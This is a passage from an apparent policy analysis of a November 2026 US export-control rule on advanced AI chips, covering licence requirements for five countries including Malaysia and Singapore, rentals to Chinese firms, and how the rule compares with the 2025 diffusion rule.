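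The exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social-media users. It matters most for ByteDance. Racks of GB200s using the 628 megawatts it was due to lease in Malaysia would exceed the threshold more than 1,000 times over. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok, but its suppliers would need a licence for chips that train or run its chatbots. Because the same chips can do both, a data centre would need to know a good deal about its tenant's work, and a dishonest tenant would have an obvious reason to claim the exception.

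Companies already supplying this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews the applications case by case. It also made claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Many data centres had relied on BIS's advice that renting was allowed.

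The exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement. Oracle can therefore import any number of chips into Malaysia for its other customers without a licence, but it needs one to serve ByteDance above the threshold. ByteDance was one of Oracle's biggest customers, so the new rule could cost Oracle more than the old 7% limit would have.

### Chips sold to China itself

In January 2026, BIS made it easier to sell H200-class chips to Chinese companies in China by moving to case-by-case review. Ten months later, it restricted what those companies could rent abroad.

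An independent laboratory must check the chips in every shipment before they leave the United States. The buyer must screen its customers and may not use the chips for military purposes. The exporter's application must also list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is based in one of them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

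These conditions would give BIS fairly detailed information about each approved buyer, but they do less to limit the total number of chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). That is true of Nvidia's newest products, but the H200 is still more powerful than the H100s for which a Thai university now needs a licence.

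A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s in Shenzhen, and a data centre in Johor can apply to rent chips to the same company. BIS considers both applications case by case. Treating them alike makes some sense, because a Chinese company could otherwise avoid the conditions on H200 sales by renting. But asking Malaysia and Singapore to guard against the diversion of chips to China is awkward when Washington itself may license sales there.

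### Poland, Switzerland and Israel

Polish and Swiss buyers can import any number of chips for domestic use without a licence, unless they have a parent company in an embargoed country or rent too much computing power to Chinese customers. Both countries are in the trusted group A:5, and neither is among the five countries BIS named. Poland now has the same terms as Germany in the regulations as well as in practice.

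Israel belongs to D:4, one of the groups for which BIS restored the licence requirement, but the 2023 requirement exempted Israel because it is also in A:6. Morrison Foerster describes the change as a return to the prior requirements. Assuming BIS restored the exemption too, Israeli buyers still need no licence.

Membership of A:6 does not protect a country from being named, however. Singapore was in A:6 too.

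The rule still affects companies from all three countries when they invest in Southeast Asia or Brazil. A Swiss drug company that wants AI chips for a laboratory in Singapore needs a licence, while an American competitor there does not. The diffusion rule would have treated Swiss companies worse than German ones, whereas the new rule treats both worse than American ones, but only in the five countries.

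### Singapore: "trusted access"

Singapore responded politely and started negotiating. Its trade and digital ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Digital minister Josephine Teo, who was in San Francisco that day, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026). She also said Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed was continuing (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026).

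Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then said Singapore could help American officials check how companies there were using AI chips, and would act firmly against any that used the country to get round export controls (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

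The timing was embarrassing for both sides. BIS dated its press release 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

### Malaysia: "give us a list"

Malaysia has more to lose, since it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Garekar warned that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. Yet Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply and said the rules would give investors "clear direction".

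He was less accommodating about the accusation behind them, saying Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. The government was nonetheless investigating Megaspeed's local unit. The next day it promised to review chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). It also told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with the blacklisted companies.

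On 1 December Johari told parliament that enforcement was difficult because Malaysian officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. He had asked Washington for the importers' names.

This is a fair question, but it also helps explain why Washington was worried. Malaysia requires notice before American AI chips leave the country, but a smuggler would not give it, so officials need to know which chips came in to notice that some are missing. The new licence applications and the reports on sales to American companies should give BIS most of the names for future shipments, but these will help Malaysia only if BIS shares them.

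Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had raised the restrictions with Trump at a summit in Manila. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips American companies make there go only to the United States, but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

BIS's summary of the rule contains no such condition. The rule concerns advanced chips going into Malaysia, while Anwar was talking about chips that factories in Malaysia make for export. He may have been describing a demand from the wider trade talks. His refusal also has little effect on the new rule, which does not stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysian factories. On American investment, he told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its semiconductor industry to advance.

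### Compared with the three tiers

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of a country on no list | Licence for large orders, up to a cap | No licence for most buyers |
| Countries it names | 18 to favour | Five to restrict, besides the older country groups |
| Stated grounds | Measures against diversion, and conditions for using AI in the common interest | Risk of diversion |
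| National cap | 790 million TPP over three years | None |
| Headquarters test | Favours companies from the United States and the 18 countries | In the five countries, favours only American companies |
| US companies abroad | Approved operators limited to 7% of their computing power in one second-tier country | No licence or percentage limit in the five countries, but exporters must report |
| Rentals to Chinese companies | Limits mainly on training the largest models | Licence above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
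| Pressure on governments | A higher cap for those that give assurances | Penalties for those that tolerate evasion |

The new rule targets risky countries directly, whereas the diffusion rule restricted about 150 countries to reach a few risky ones. That is why Poland and Estonia have not protested as they did in January 2025. The new rule also gives a clearer reason for its restrictions. Polish officials never learned what their country lacked, but Malaysian officials know that Washington is worried about chips reaching China and can point to inspections, prosecutions or better records. BIS has not said how much such evidence would be enough.

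The new rule comes closer to the narrower control on countries of particular concern that CNAS asked for in early 2025. But CNAS also wanted small quantities of chips to be easy to export, and exporting them to the five countries is no longer easy.

Washington now tries to influence other governments by threatening penalties instead of promising a higher cap. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system among the possible consequences. Import restrictions could affect a country's trade in goods unrelated to AI. Countries other than the five could also face these penalties, including Poland if its government ignored large-scale rentals to Chinese companies.
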